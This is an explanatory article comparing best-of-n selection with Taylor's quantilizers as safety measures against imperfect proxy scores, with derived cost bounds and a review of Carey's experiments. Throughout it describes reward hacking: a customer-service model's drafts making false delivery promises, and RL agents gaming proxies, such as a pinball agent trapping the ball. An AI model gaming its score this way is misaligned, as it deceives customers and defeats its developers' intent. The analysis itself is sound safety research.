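# Best-of-n selection compared with quantilizers

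## What are quantilizers and best-of-n selection?

Quantilizers and best-of-n selection are two rules for choosing one of an AI system's possible outputs when the only score available for ranking them is imperfect. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the possible outputs, say the top 10 percent. Best-of-n selection draws a fixed number of outputs, say ten, and keeps the one with the highest score. The quantilizer comes from theoretical work on AI safety, and there is a proven limit on the harm it can do on average. Best-of-n comes from engineering practice with language models. People who know both sometimes treat best-of-n as an easy way to get a quantilizer. If they are right, a very common practice already carries the quantilizer's safety guarantee.

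### A score that leaves something out

Any computable score covers only part of what people care about, and an output may rank highest at the expense of the rest. In its announcement *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Language model researchers usually call this kind of failure reward hacking. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) describe it as behaviour that satisfies the given objective without achieving the intended result.

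Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and a customer asks about a late parcel. The model can write any number of draft replies. A second program scores each draft by predicting how satisfied the customer will be on reading it. The score doesn't depend on whether the reply is true. Suppose also that one draft in a thousand promises delivery tomorrow, which the shop cannot do, and that these drafts score higher than all others because nothing pleases a waiting customer more.

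The *base distribution* is the distribution over outputs before any selection. Here, it gives the probability that the model writes each possible draft. The *proxy* is the imperfect score used to rank the drafts. It may come from a reward model (a model trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer), a suite of software tests, or another language model acting as a judge. *Cost* is the harm or lost value that the proxy does not measure, expressed as a non-negative number. In this example, an honest draft costs nothing, and a draft with the false promise costs the shop 100 dollars in refunds and goodwill. A draft sent without any selection then costs ten cents on average.

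The *quantile* of an output is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than that output. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training language models, uses the same definition. A draft at quantile 0.9 scores at least as high as 90 percent of what the model would write. The drafts with the false promise all lie above 0.999. A draft's quantile depends on all the drafts the model might have written, so it can't be determined from that draft alone. An easy way to estimate it is to draw more drafts and calculate the share that score no higher. In the *BOND* experiments, this estimate was effective even with few samples.

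Quantiles are useful here because both selection rules depend only on the order of the scores. If the shop doubled every score, or squared every positive one, both rules would behave the same way. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a study of when best-of-n goes wrong, therefore treats average true quality as a function of the quantile rather than the raw score. The proxy's errors then appear in the shape of a single curve, and a selection rule's results depend on which part of the curve it draws from.

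### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, defined the quantilizer in a forum post in September 2015. She developed the idea in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper in the proceedings of AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. She proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Theorists often use this agent as a model of a very capable AI system.

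A q-quantilizer, where q is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sorts the possible actions by expected utility and then samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. The sampling follows the base probabilities, so that if one draft in the top fraction is twice as common as another before selection, it is still twice as common afterwards. Write p(y) for the base probability of an output y. Taylor's definition then has three cases:

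- If y, together with everything that scores at least as high, makes up no more than a share q of the base distribution, the quantilizer returns y with probability p(y)/q.
- If the outputs that score strictly higher than y already fill the share q, the quantilizer never returns y.
- If the edge of the top fraction falls inside a group of outputs with equal scores, those outputs split the remaining probability in proportion to p.

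The rule for ties matters because real scores are often coarse. Suppose the shop's program awarded whole stars, with 4 percent of drafts getting five stars and another 20 percent getting four. A 0.1-quantilizer would send a five-star draft 40 percent of the time (0.04 divided by 0.1) and a four-star draft the other 60 percent.

The factor 1/q in the definition is a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an output is after selection than under the base distribution. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the ratio is 10 for outputs in the top tenth, if there are no ties at the edge, and zero for all others. In the original example, with scores finer than stars, the 0.1-quantilizer therefore raises the chance that the shop sends the false promise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, while a maximizer would send it every time.

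With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, which is imitation if that distribution records what people do. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer, though only over actions that have some probability under the base distribution. Taylor was interested in the values in between. In MIRI's description of her paper, the base distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, and the agent would then behave "like a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer". The utility function would steer it towards good outcomes, perhaps by routes no person would have thought of, while the human base distribution would keep it near safer and more predictable strategies.

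MIRI presents quantilization as a way to make precise an older idea, satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough. A satisficer that aims only to reach some threshold might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to do so. A quantilizer is less likely to do this, because handing a decision to a new maximizer would be bizarre by the standards of a human base distribution, and a q-quantilizer can make a bizarre action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. The same limit applies when an AI system that is supposed to cure cancer finds that it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of another fatal illness.

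Taylor proved that the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, but she did not claim that this makes it safe everywhere. According to MIRI, she found that the method depends heavily on how one specifies the base distribution, and that it behaves poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

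### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n is simpler to state. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, put it in one line, and as an algorithm it has three steps:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the base distribution.
2. Score each candidate with the proxy.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie.

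With n = 1, best-of-n returns a plain sample from the base distribution, as a quantilizer does with q = 1. As n grows without limit, best-of-n approaches maximization over what the base distribution can produce, as a quantilizer does when q approaches 0. These shared limits are probably a good part of why people take the two rules for the same thing. But best-of-n doesn't require knowing where the top tenth of the base distribution begins, because it ranks the n candidates only against one another.

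Some papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling". The name is confusing because in statistics, rejection sampling means drawing samples one at a time until one passes a test. If the test is whether a draft scores in the top tenth of the base distribution, this method gives an exact quantilizer. Best-of-n has no such test, so it returns the best of its n candidates even when all of them are poor.

Ichihara and colleagues cite two early studies as evidence that best-of-n works. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize text in 2020, and Nakano and colleagues built a question-answering model in 2021. Best-of-n was appealing because it lets developers use a reward model without training the language model any further. If people's preferences change, developers only need to update the reward model. The drawback is that generating n candidates takes about n times as much compute as generating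 one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes best-of-n as using the reward model for reranking rather than training, and notes that developers can add it to almost any model. That includes models that have already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards outputs a reward model scores highly. The base distribution then comes from a model that developers have already optimized once, quite possibly against a similar proxy, rather than from one trained only to predict text.

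A larger n raises the proxy score and moves the outputs further from the base. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) measures that movement, as most of this literature does, by the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is zero when selection changes nothing. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when a few rare outputs become many times more likely. A quantilizer is designed to prevent any output's likelihood from increasing by more than a fixed multiple.

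Best-of-n has found new use with coding agents, which are language models that carry out software tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. In one approach, the agent makes several complete attempts at a task in parallel, a judging model scores them, and the best is kept. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Kwok and colleagues in which this approach raised results on two software benchmarks. It also points out that an agent working on someone's own computer cannot easily make eight separate attempts, because it has only that one computer. The paper's own experiments therefore use selection at every turn. A generator model proposes four or eight possible next actions, a stronger selector model picks one, and the agent executes only that one. Accuracy on long command-line tasks rose by 5 to 10 percent.

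The selector in those experiments reads the candidates as a list and picks the one most likely to make real progress, without scoring them. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that its choice may be partly random and may depend on which other candidates are in the list. Best-of-n in the strict sense assumes a fixed ranking of all possible outputs, but here the ranking is at most implicit. Any guarantee that depends on the ranking therefore applies to such systems only approximately.

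The other current use is in post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model after its initial training on text. *BOND* fine-tunes a model so that a single sample from it resembles one chosen by best-of-n selection. Developers then generate the n candidates during training instead of each time a user asks a question. The model's answers still reflect the selection, though a user who sees only one answer cannot tell that it took place.

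### Who connected the two, and what might be wrong with the connection

The link between the methods comes mostly from informal writing. In the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn proposes using a generative model trained on human behaviour to supply the trusted base distribution that a quantilizer needs. To quantilize, he suggests sampling 1/q times and returning the top output, which makes a 0.1-quantilizer the same as best-of-10. Jermyn calls this construction naive, and his post is about whether such a system can gain power without losing safety. In another forum discussion, a commenter describes the exact method (estimate the score at the chosen percentile by sampling, then reject every draw below it) and says that taking the best of N samples is simpler and "almost as good", but neither the commenter nor Jermyn derives how good the approximation is.

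There are two reasons for doubt. The more obvious is that best-of-n always takes its highest-scoring candidate. A quantilizer doesn't favor higher scores within its top fraction, so a draft at quantile 0.91 is as eligible as one at 0.9995. If the shop draws ten drafts and one of them contains the false promise, best-of-10 is certain to send it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that as the number of candidates grows, the top-scoring one is increasingly likely to have an overestimated score. Past some point a higher proxy score may go with lower true quality, which researchers call *overoptimization*. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, report that recent theory has faulted best-of-n on these grounds, though their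 paper re-examines that verdict. In the shop example, however, ten drafts will seldom include a false promise, and we can calculate whether that rarity makes up for the certainty of choosing a bad draft when there is one.

The other worry is the base distribution. Taylor had in mind a distribution of human actions that there was reason to trust, whereas best-of-n in practice draws from whatever model is available. Every output it returns comes from that model, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how probable the exploit is under the model and how many candidates it draws. That is reassuring only if exploits are rare. Suppose the shop's model put the false promise in half of its drafts. Ten drafts would then include at least one false promise with probability 1023/1024, and best-of-10 would send it. A true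 0.1-quantilizer would do no better, because its entire top tenth would consist of false promises. A commenter under Jermyn's post expects this problem to matter more than the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety. If that is right, even a perfect match between best-of-n and a quantilizer would be less reassuring than it seems.

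## Does best-of-n keep the quantilizer's bound on expected cost?

Best-of-n keeps the quantilizer's bound on expected cost, with n in place of 1/q. If the shop draws ten drafts and sends the highest scorer, its average cost per reply is at most ten times what it would be if it sent drafts without selection. A 0.1-quantilizer has the same limit, but the limit holds for a different reason in each case, and it doesn't cover some kinds of loss.

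### Why a quantilizer has the bound

By Taylor's theorem, a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of a sample from the base distribution, for any cost function that is never negative. In MIRI's summary, the factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds even if nobody can write the cost function down or knows what it measures. This matters because developers who could list every harm in advance would include them as penalties in the score.

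Taylor measured cost relative to doing nothing. Let V be what people really value. The cost of an action is the amount by which its expected V falls short of the expected V of doing nothing, or zero if there is no shortfall. For the shop, doing nothing means leaving the customer without a reply. A clumsy but accurate reply has zero cost if it leaves the customer at least as well off as no reply would. An excellent reply also has zero cost, because the definition gives no credit for benefits.

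The theorem follows from the cap on the likelihood ratio. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the cap as a lemma. Write s(y) for the probability that the quantilizer returns output y. Then, for every y,

s(y) ≤ p(y)/q.

Taylor's definition makes this plain for every output except one at the edge of the top fraction. That output gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than p(y)/q, because this output and everything above it together make up at least a share q of the base distribution. Now multiply both sides by c(y). The inequality survives because c(y) isn't negative. Adding up over all outputs gives

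sum of s(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) × sum of p(y)c(y).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base's.

The converse also holds. If a selection rule makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, a cost that falls on that output alone will break the bound. So a rule satisfies the quantilizer's bound for every cost exactly when it satisfies the quantilizer's cap on how much more likely any output can become.

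A maximizer has no useful cap on expected cost. If the top-scoring draft has a base probability of one in a trillion, always sending it gives a likelihood ratio of a trillion. Carey points out that mixing in some imitation doesn't necessarily help. An algorithm that maximizes a weighted sum of the proxy and a reward for resembling the demonstrations still picks a single action. If the possible actions form a continuum, that action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

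Best-of-n also returns the top scorer, but it avoids this problem because it chooses from a small random batch, which seldom contains a rare output.

### Why best-of-n has it too

The proof below is original arithmetic rather than a published theorem, though it is so short that others have probably noticed it. Call the n candidates Y1 to Yn, and let C be the expected cost of one plain draw from the base distribution. The output that best-of-n returns is one of the candidates, and none of the others has a negative cost. Its cost is therefore no greater than the total:

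cost of the chosen candidate ≤ c(Y1) + c(Y2) + … + c(Yn).

Each candidate follows the base distribution, so each term on the right has expected value C. Expected values add, so the whole right side has expected value nC. The expected cost of best-of-n is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution.

In the shop, each draft would cost ten cents on average if sent, so sending all ten would cost one dollar on average. The shop sends only one of the ten, which can't cost more than sending them all, so its expected cost is at most one dollar.

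The cap can also be read off an exact formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, assume that no two outputs have the same score and that the number of possible outputs is finite. Let F be the quantile of an output y, and let G be the share of the base distribution that scores strictly lower than y. The best of n independent draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability Fⁿ. It scores strictly lower than y with probability Gⁿ. Best-of-n therefore returns y with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, which factorizes:

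Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹).

The first factor is p(y), and the second is a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so best-of-n returns y with probability at most n times p(y). Beirami and colleagues derived the formula to study KL divergence and don't discuss cost, but this bound follows from their formula in one step.

For common outputs, the true ratio stays well below n. Best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n independent draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p(y))ⁿ. If the model can write only two replies and each is equally likely, selection can at most double the probability of either. The ratio comes close to n only for outputs so rare that a batch seldom contains two of them.

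#### The selector doesn't matter

The proof by summing doesn't use the proxy. If a disgruntled employee reads all ten drafts and always sends the one that will hurt the shop most, the shop's expected cost is still at most ten times the base's. The bound also holds if the scores are noisy, if someone has reversed the ranking by mistake, or if an attacker has tampered with the reward model. It also covers a single choice by the selector model in Bhandari and colleagues' coding experiments, because the proof doesn't need a fixed ranking of all outputs.

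So the bound for best-of-n comes entirely from the limited number of draws, not from choosing mildly. A quantilizer's bound also holds if an adversary sets the score, but only when the final pick within the top fraction is random. If the employee could search the whole top tenth of the base distribution and choose freely, he would find a false promise every time. Best-of-10 lets him choose freely among only ten drafts.

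Rejection sampling, which gives an exact quantilizer when there are no ties at the edge, takes 1/q draws on average to find a draft in the top fraction. The chosen draft can't cost more than all the drafts drawn, and by Wald's identity their expected total cost is the average number of draws times C, which is again C/q. The same arithmetic applies to sampling until an output passes a test. If one output in 5,000 passes, the factor is 5,000, whatever the test was meant to check.

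#### What each draw has to satisfy

The bound for best-of-n doesn't require independent draws, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related. If all ten drafts were copies of a single random draft, the bound would still hold, and selection would leave the expected cost unchanged. A developer might instead arrange the draws so that two harmful drafts never appear in the same batch. The chance that a batch contains a harmful draft would then be exactly ten times the base rate, and the employee could raise the expected cost to the bound.

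The proof requires each draw, taken by itself, to follow the base distribution. Some common shortcuts break this condition. If the shop asks the model for ten different replies in a single response, the model writes the tenth after seeing the other nine, and it may well produce something it would almost never write alone. If a developer raises the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, the bound still holds, but relative to the distribution at the higher temperature, whose average cost may be greater. And if the system revises its drafts in response to their scores, the number of final candidates no longer limits the search.

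#### The cap also limits benefits

The proof also holds when c measures something good. If one draft in a thousand is brilliant, best-of-10 can deliver a brilliant reply at most 1 percent of the time, however good the reward model is. Sriraman and Block describe the same limit in terms of performance. They note that if the base model gives good outputs much less probability than some better model does, best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to match the better model. They use a quantity called coverage, which is the share of a distribution's outputs whose likelihood ratio against the base is at least M. Best-of-n caps this ratio at n, so its coverage is zero whenever M is greater than n.

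Their main result is that a well-tuned best-of-n achieves the highest possible win rate in pairwise comparisons, provided that the proxy usually identifies the better of two typical outputs correctly. The cost bound is a weaker guarantee, but it needs no such assumption. It holds even for a shop whose proxy is worthless, though that shop has no reason to expect better replies. Sriraman and Block also find that reward hacking remains possible in their setting when n is large, which is also when the cost bound is weakest.

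### One harmful draft in a thousand

In the shop example, the chance that a batch of ten drafts contains a false promise is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.996 percent. Best-of-10 always sends a false promise if the batch contains one, but so few batches do that its risk is close to the 0.1-quantilizer's 1 percent. The risk is slightly lower for best-of-10 because a batch occasionally contains more than one false promise and the shop can send only one. At 100 dollars for each false promise, the average cost per reply is 99.6 cents with best-of-10 and one dollar with the quantilizer.

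The outcome is different if the harmful drafts rank elsewhere:

| Where harmful drafts rank | Base distribution | Best-of-10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above all others | 0.1% | 0.996% | 1% |
| Anywhere, because the score is unrelated to harm | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Below all others | 0.1% | practically 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the score is unrelated to harm, so selecting on it doesn't change the share of harmful replies. In the bottom row, best-of-10 sends a harmful draft only if all ten are harmful, which happens once in 10³⁰ batches. The bound is 1 percent in every row because it covers the worst possible relation between score and harm. A shop with a reasonable proxy will usually have a much lower risk.

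The bound on expected cost grows in proportion to n. With 1,000 drafts, best-of-n sends the false promise 63 percent of the time if it still scores highest. Beirami and colleagues conclude that n below 1,000 is enough for a very good trade-off between winning comparisons and staying close to the base model. At the upper end of that range, the bound is almost 1,000 times the base model's expected cost. If a shop can bear an average loss of one dollar per reply and the base model's expected cost is ten cents, the bound guarantees that the shop stays within its limit only up to n = 10.

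The bound also limits only the average cost, so it is the same for frequent small losses and rare enormous ones if their averages are equal. Suppose that instead of the false promise, one draft in a billion would cost 100 million dollars. The base cost is again ten cents, and the limit for best-of-10 is again a dollar. A shop owner who would go bankrupt from the 100-million-dollar loss might reasonably refuse to treat the two cases as equal.

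### Which losses the bound covers

So far, everything the proxy fails to measure has counted as a cost of zero or more. Real outputs can also have good effects that the proxy misses. Carey allows for both by treating true performance as the sum of an explicit reward, which is the proxy, and an implicit reward, which is everything the proxy leaves out and may be positive or negative. His only assumption about the base distribution is that its average implicit reward is at least −k, for some known k. His reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should then get it right in the demonstrations. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how high and how low implicit reward can go.

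#### Good surprises have a limit

Suppose no output has an implicit reward above some ceiling b, while losses may be of any size. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to this case. The proof uses nothing about quantilizers except the cap, so it carries over to best-of-n once n replaces 1/q. For each output, take b minus the implicit reward. This shortfall is never negative, so it behaves like a cost. Its average under the base distribution is at most b + k, and after best-of-n selection it is therefore at most n(b + k). Average implicit reward after selection is then at least

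b − n(b + k) = −nk − (n − 1)b.

With b = 0, this is the original bound. In the shop, k is ten cents, so the average unmeasured loss under best-of-10 is at most a dollar.

Best-of-n can increase the average loss much more when the ceiling b is positive. Suppose each honest reply wins five dollars' worth of goodwill that the score doesn't measure, and each false promise loses 5,095 dollars. The average across all drafts is a loss of ten cents. With b at five dollars, the formula allows an average loss of up to 46 dollars per reply after best-of-10 selection. If the false promises score highest, the actual average loss is 45.77 dollars. The average loss was small before selection only because the gains and losses almost cancelled. Selection made the losses about ten times as frequent without adding to the gains.

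Taylor had this worry about human behaviour in general. Many ordinary actions might have very good or very bad long-term consequences that a sufficiently capable system could predict. A person without such foresight takes both kinds of action, and their effects roughly cancel. A quantilizer might keep most of the expected cost and lose the expected benefit. Measuring cost against doing nothing doesn't remove the problem. In the five-dollar example, an unselected draft then has an expected cost of 5.10 dollars, and a bound of ten times that is true but gives little protection. Best-of-n has the same weakness, since it too can favour the harmful outputs over the beneficial ones.

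#### Losses have a limit, but good surprises do not

Now suppose an output can lose at most 20 dollars in ways the proxy misses, while unmeasured benefits may be of any size. A maximizer then guarantees the highest available proxy score minus 20 dollars. Imitation, which means sampling from the base distribution without selection, guarantees the base's average proxy score minus k. Carey proves that every other strategy guarantees at most a weighted average of these two amounts, so no strategy can guarantee more than the larger one.

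Best-of-n can do badly here because the low-scoring drafts might have all the unmeasured benefits. Those benefits would keep the base's average reasonable, but a shop using best-of-n would almost never send those drafts, and each draft it did send could lose the full 20 dollars. The worst case would then be nearly as bad as with a maximizer, and the proxy score would be lower, so a shop that can accept a 20-dollar loss may as well maximize.

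#### Neither has a limit

When implicit reward can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Suppose every draft in the top half of the ranking loses M dollars in unmeasured value and every draft in the bottom half gains M dollars, so the base distribution averages zero. Best-of-2, the smallest amount of selection best-of-n can apply, sends a top-half draft unless both draws come from the bottom half. It therefore sends a top-half draft three times in four and loses M/2 dollars on average. A 0.5-quantilizer always sends a top-half draft and loses M dollars. Both losses are unbounded because M can be any number. Carey proves that the same construction produces unbounded losses for every strategy that differs from the base distribution.

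For a reply about a parcel, it seems fair to assume a limit on the unexpected good it can do. The best possible reply keeps a customer, and the shop can estimate what that is worth. Such a limit is harder to set for a system that runs a company or conducts research, because its actions might have very large good or bad effects. The factor of n is still correct for that system's costs measured against doing nothing, but the base's expected cost may be so large that a bound of ten times that amount rules out very little.

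### Carey's three experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks he adapted from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning environments. In each task, he gave the learning system a proxy that differed from true performance.

- In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a finishing point in as few steps as possible. The proxy was how far to the right the car was at each step. The demonstrations were 901 runs that the experimenter played by hand.
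- Hopper is a simulated robot that should move forward and stay upright. The proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle, averaged over the run. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations in around four hours.
- In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the proxy was the ordinary game score. True performance was the score minus a penalty for time that the ball spent trapped between the two upper-right bumpers, where a player can collect points indefinitely. The 380 demonstrations came from an existing dataset.

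To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy them. He describes using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but he plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. He compared these networks with one that copied all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the proxy.

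All three reinforcement learning agents gamed the proxy, getting high proxy scores but low true performance. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on every task.

The results were much weaker against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" holds on every task only for the reinforcement learning baseline.

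The pattern also doesn't match the theory. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the quantilizer has a guarantee, because only there does implicit reward have a ceiling (the penalty can only lower the score). Yet quantilization did best in Hopper. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a lower bound on performance and doesn't guarantee an improvement on imitation, but the experiments lend the bound little support. A simpler explanation for Hopper is that leaning forward was correlated with better performance in the human demonstrations, so the proxy was a decent guide within the range they covered.

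The amount of data may also have mattered. The top 1 percent of the Hopper demonstrations is about 38 runs, compared with nine for Mountain Car and about four for Video Pinball. A network that learns a game from four examples probably won't play it well, whatever the proxy. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations rather than the base distribution, and the trained networks only approximated the distribution they were supposed to copy. Such a network may take actions that no demonstrator took, and the cap of 1/q doesn't hold for those actions.

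Best-of-n avoids the second error when it runs at the time of use, because it returns an actual draw from the base distribution. The cap of n then holds exactly. If a developer instead follows *BOND* and trains a model to imitate best-of-n, the model only approximates it, so the cap may fail for rare outputs.

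## Is taking the single best draw more extreme than drawing from the top fraction?

Taking the single best draw is less extreme than drawing from the top fraction if both rules have the same cap on how much more likely they can make any output. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can both make an output at most ten times as likely, but best-of-10 returns lower-scoring outputs on average and is slightly less likely to return one from the very top of the ranking. Taking the single best draw is more extreme if we compare rules with the same average quantile. A quantilizer can match the average quantile of best-of-10 with a cap of only 5.5, so best-of-10 allows nearly twice the worst-case harm for the same gain in rank.

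### The two rules as curves

A curve over the quantile scale describes each rule completely, because both rules depend only on the order of the scores. An output's quantile u runs from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to 1 at the top, and the curve's height at u is the likelihood ratio of an output there. For the base distribution the curve is flat at 1, since a tenth of its draws fall in each tenth of the scale. This assumes that no two outputs tie and that each output is very improbable, which is close to true for replies of more than a few words.

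For a q-quantilizer, the curve is a step. Its height is 0 for quantiles below 1 − q and 1/q for those above.

For best-of-n, the curve rises smoothly. The highest of n independent draws lies at or below u with probability uⁿ. The height of the curve is the rate at which this probability grows with u, or n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is the density of the Beta(n, 1) distribution. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for visual models, derives the curve this way.

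With ten draws, the height is 10u⁹, which is only 0.02 at the middle of the ranking. It passes 1 at quantile 0.774, so selection makes outputs above that point more likely. It is 3.9 at quantile 0.9, 6.3 at 0.95 and 9.1 at 0.99, and it reaches the cap of 10 only at the very top. An output at quantile 0.8 is therefore about a third more likely under best-of-10 than without selection, while a 0.1-quantilizer never returns it.

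The curves are enough to work out the average of anything after selection. Let Q(u) be the average true quality, or the average cost, of outputs at quantile u. In *Whether or Where?*, the average under best-of-n is

∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

For a quantilizer, the same average is

(1/q) × ∫ Q(u) du, taken from 1 − q to 1.

Both formulas contain the same Q, so any difference between the rules in quality or cost comes from the difference between the two curves.

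### Comparing them at the same cap

Best-of-10 returns a draft from outside the top tenth whenever all ten draws fall outside it. This happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so about that share of the shop's replies would be drafts that a 0.1-quantilizer never sends. The average quantile under best-of-n is n/(n + 1), which is 0.909 for ten draws. The 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95, the midpoint of the top tenth.

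Best-of-10 returns an output from the top 1 percent with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, compared with 10 percent for a quantilizer that samples from the top 10 percent. So although best-of-10 is milder, it isn't much safer against the outputs people worry about most. It is milder mainly because some batches of ten contain nothing very good.

The comparison comes out the same way for a slice of any size at the top of the ranking. Let t be the share of the base distribution in that slice. The chance that at least one of n draws lands in it can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

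1 − (1 − t)ⁿ ≤ nt.

The left side is the probability that best-of-n returns an output from the top slice. A quantilizer with q = 1/n does so with probability nt, or with certainty if the slice holds more than the top 1/n. Best-of-n is therefore never more likely than the quantilizer to return an output from a top slice of any size. If cost never falls as the score rises, the expected cost of best-of-n is therefore no higher than the quantilizer's.

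This can fail if the harmful outputs rank a little lower. Suppose they all lie between quantiles 0.8 and 0.9. A 0.1-quantilizer never returns them, but best-of-10 returns one 24 percent of the time. An operator who trusts the top tenth of the ranking and distrusts the next tenth has a good reason to want the quantilizer's sharp cutoff.

Larger values of n give similar results. *Whether or Where?* gives the example of 64 draws. In that case, 47 percent of the outputs selected by best-of-n come from the top 1 percent, compared with 64 percent for a quantilizer with the same cap. The chance that best-of-n returns something from outside the top 1/n rises slowly with n but never exceeds 37 percent.

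#### Why best-of-n looks more extreme than it is

The intuition that best-of-n must be more extreme is partly right, because always taking the highest scorer pushes the choice upwards within the top tenth. Among the outputs that best-of-10 returns from the top tenth, 14.7 percent are in the top 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for the quantilizer. But best-of-10 returns an output from the top tenth only 65 percent of the time, so overall it returns one from the top 1 percent slightly less often than the quantilizer does.

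Best-of-n is itself a quantilizer with a random q. Suppose the shop draws ten drafts, and the second-best one is at quantile 0.85 of the base distribution. Given only this, the best draft is equally likely to be anywhere in the top 15 percent, so for this batch best-of-10 acts as a 0.15-quantilizer. In another batch the second-best draft might be at 0.98, and best-of-10 would act as a 0.02-quantilizer.

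This decomposition is original arithmetic, and it holds for any n of at least 2. The value of q is the share of the base distribution that scores above the runner-up. The runner-up's quantile t has density n(n − 1)tⁿ⁻²(1 − t), from which two averages follow:

- The average of q is 2/(n + 1).
- The average of 1/q is n.

With ten draws, q averages 0.18 and exceeds 0.1 in 74 percent of batches, so best-of-10 is usually milder than a 0.1-quantilizer. But in a few batches q is tiny, which makes 1/q very large and raises the average of 1/q to 10. This average is the likelihood ratio for an output at the very top, which every one of these random quantilizers can return. The cap of n on the likelihood ratio therefore depends heavily on the few batches in which two candidates both score very high.

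### Comparing them at the same average quantile

A developer usually chooses n for the improvement it brings, so it also makes sense to match the rules on improvement. If there are no ties, the average quantile of a selected output equals its *win rate*, the probability that it scores higher than a fresh, unselected output. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), because n + 1 independent draws are equally likely to be the highest, and n of them go to best-of-n while one is the unselected output.

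A quantilizer's average quantile is 1 − q/2. This equals best-of-n's average quantile, n/(n + 1), when q = 2/(n + 1), which is also the average of the random q above. To match best-of-10, the shop would need a quantilizer that draws from the top 18.2 percent. That quantilizer's cap is 5.5, compared with 10 for best-of-10.

With either rule, the draft sent would then outscore an unselected one 91 percent of the time. If drafts containing false promises score above all others, the quantilizer would send such a draft in 0.55 percent of replies. This would cost an average of 55 cents per reply, compared with almost a dollar for best-of-10.

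The ratio of the two caps is 2n/(n + 1). It is 1.33 for two draws and approaches 2 as n grows, so the disadvantage of best-of-n is never worse than a factor of two. For many uses that would be a small drawback, given how easy best-of-n is to run. But an operator who chose n to keep expected cost within a fixed limit could get a higher win rate within the same limit by using a quantilizer.

### Comparing them at the same KL divergence

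For a quantilizer, the KL divergence is log(1/q), because every output it returns has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1/q. For best-of-n we need the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. Under the best-of-n curve, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For ten draws, the KL divergence is 2.303 − 0.9 = 1.403 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = e⁻¹·⁴⁰³, or 0.246, so it draws from roughly the top quarter of the base distribution, with a cap of only 4.07. Its average quantile is 0.877, lower than best-of-10's 0.909.

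The table puts the three comparisons together. All the figures assume outputs without ties.

| Rule | Matches best-of-10 on | Cap | Average quantile | KL divergence | Returns from the top 1% | Returns from outside the top 10% |
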